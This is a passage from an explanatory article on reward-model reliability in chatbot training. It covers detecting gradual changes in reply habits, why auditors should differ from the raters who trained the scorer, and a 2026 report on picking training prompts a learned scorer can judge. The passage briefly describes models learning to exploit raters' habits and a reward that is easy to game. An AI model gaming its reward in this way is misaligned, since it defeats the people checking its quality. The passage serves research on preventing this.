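People can find faults that no scorer measures, as OpenAI's users and employees did with the goblins. No controlled study here measures how much this helps. The goblin case also shows its limits, since OpenAI noticed the words in November but did not find the cause until months later, after it had launched GPT-5.4.

Gradual changes in a chatbot's habits are hard to notice by reading its replies. If a habit appears in 1% of replies, a reviewer who reads 100 has a 63% chance of seeing it, but one example does not show that it is becoming more common. Reliably detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 replies from each version of the chatbot. A program can count words and phrases in samples of this size, and people can then decide which changes matter. Reviewers can concentrate on the replies with the highest scores, where the scorer's errors tend to be most common.

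The auditors should not be the people whose labels trained the scorer. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters, because the model may have learned to exploit their habits. When choosing the best of four summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with their contractors only 46% of the time (guessing would give 25%), so a chatbot that satisfied the contractors might not have satisfied the researchers.

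### Rufus-Air: choosing prompts the scorer can judge

Developers can also avoid prompts on which the scorer is unreliable. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon did this when training an open model with 106 billion parameters. Of the eight training stages, those with the most reliable rewards, such as tests of mathematical answers and computer programs, came early. Reinforcement learning with a learned scorer came last, to limit how long the model trained on a reward it could easily exploit.

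The last stage was meant to make replies concise, helpful and harmless. During the earlier stages, replies had grown longer without becoming more useful to match, and no earlier stage had checked the final reply for harmful or incoherent content. The team used a public 8-billion-parameter scorer from the Skywork series and took candidate prompts from three preference datasets. They removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise defective replies, then scored the remaining pairs.

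| Source of prompts | Usable pairs | Average score, preferred reply | Average score, rejected reply | Gap | Average length of preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 | 1,055 tokens |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 | 439 tokens |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 | 79 tokens |

HelpSteer3 did poorly in training, even though on these figures the scorer separates its good and bad replies most clearly. The reward rose slowly, and the model got worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions. Chang and colleagues conclude that the scorer could not reliably rate the model's new replies to these complex prompts. A wide gap between the scores of a dataset's good and bad replies evidently did not guarantee that the scorer would rate the model's own replies accurately.

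Prompts about precise instructions or tool use were also unsuitable, because the scorer could not determine whether a reply met complex requirements. HH-RLHF initially damaged the model's coding and instruction following, but the team chose it after removing the defective examples. The scorer could apparently judge its short, simple conversations. The team used only the prompts, so any errors in HH-RLHF's preference labels did not affect the reward.

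The reward also included a length penalty, which lowered an overlong reply's score only if that score was positive. The penalty therefore has no effect on prompts where every reply scores below zero. This rule is questionable for a Bradley–Terry scorer because its scores have no natural zero.

The final stage raised the model's win rate on the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. Scores on the other benchmarks the team monitored during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points, so the model kept its earlier skills. These results are encouraging, but another language model judged Arena-Hard, and the team reports no human comparison of replies before and after the stage. The team also describes the rejected prompt sets mostly in qualitative terms, so it is hard to tell how much of the result came from choosing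 the right prompts.
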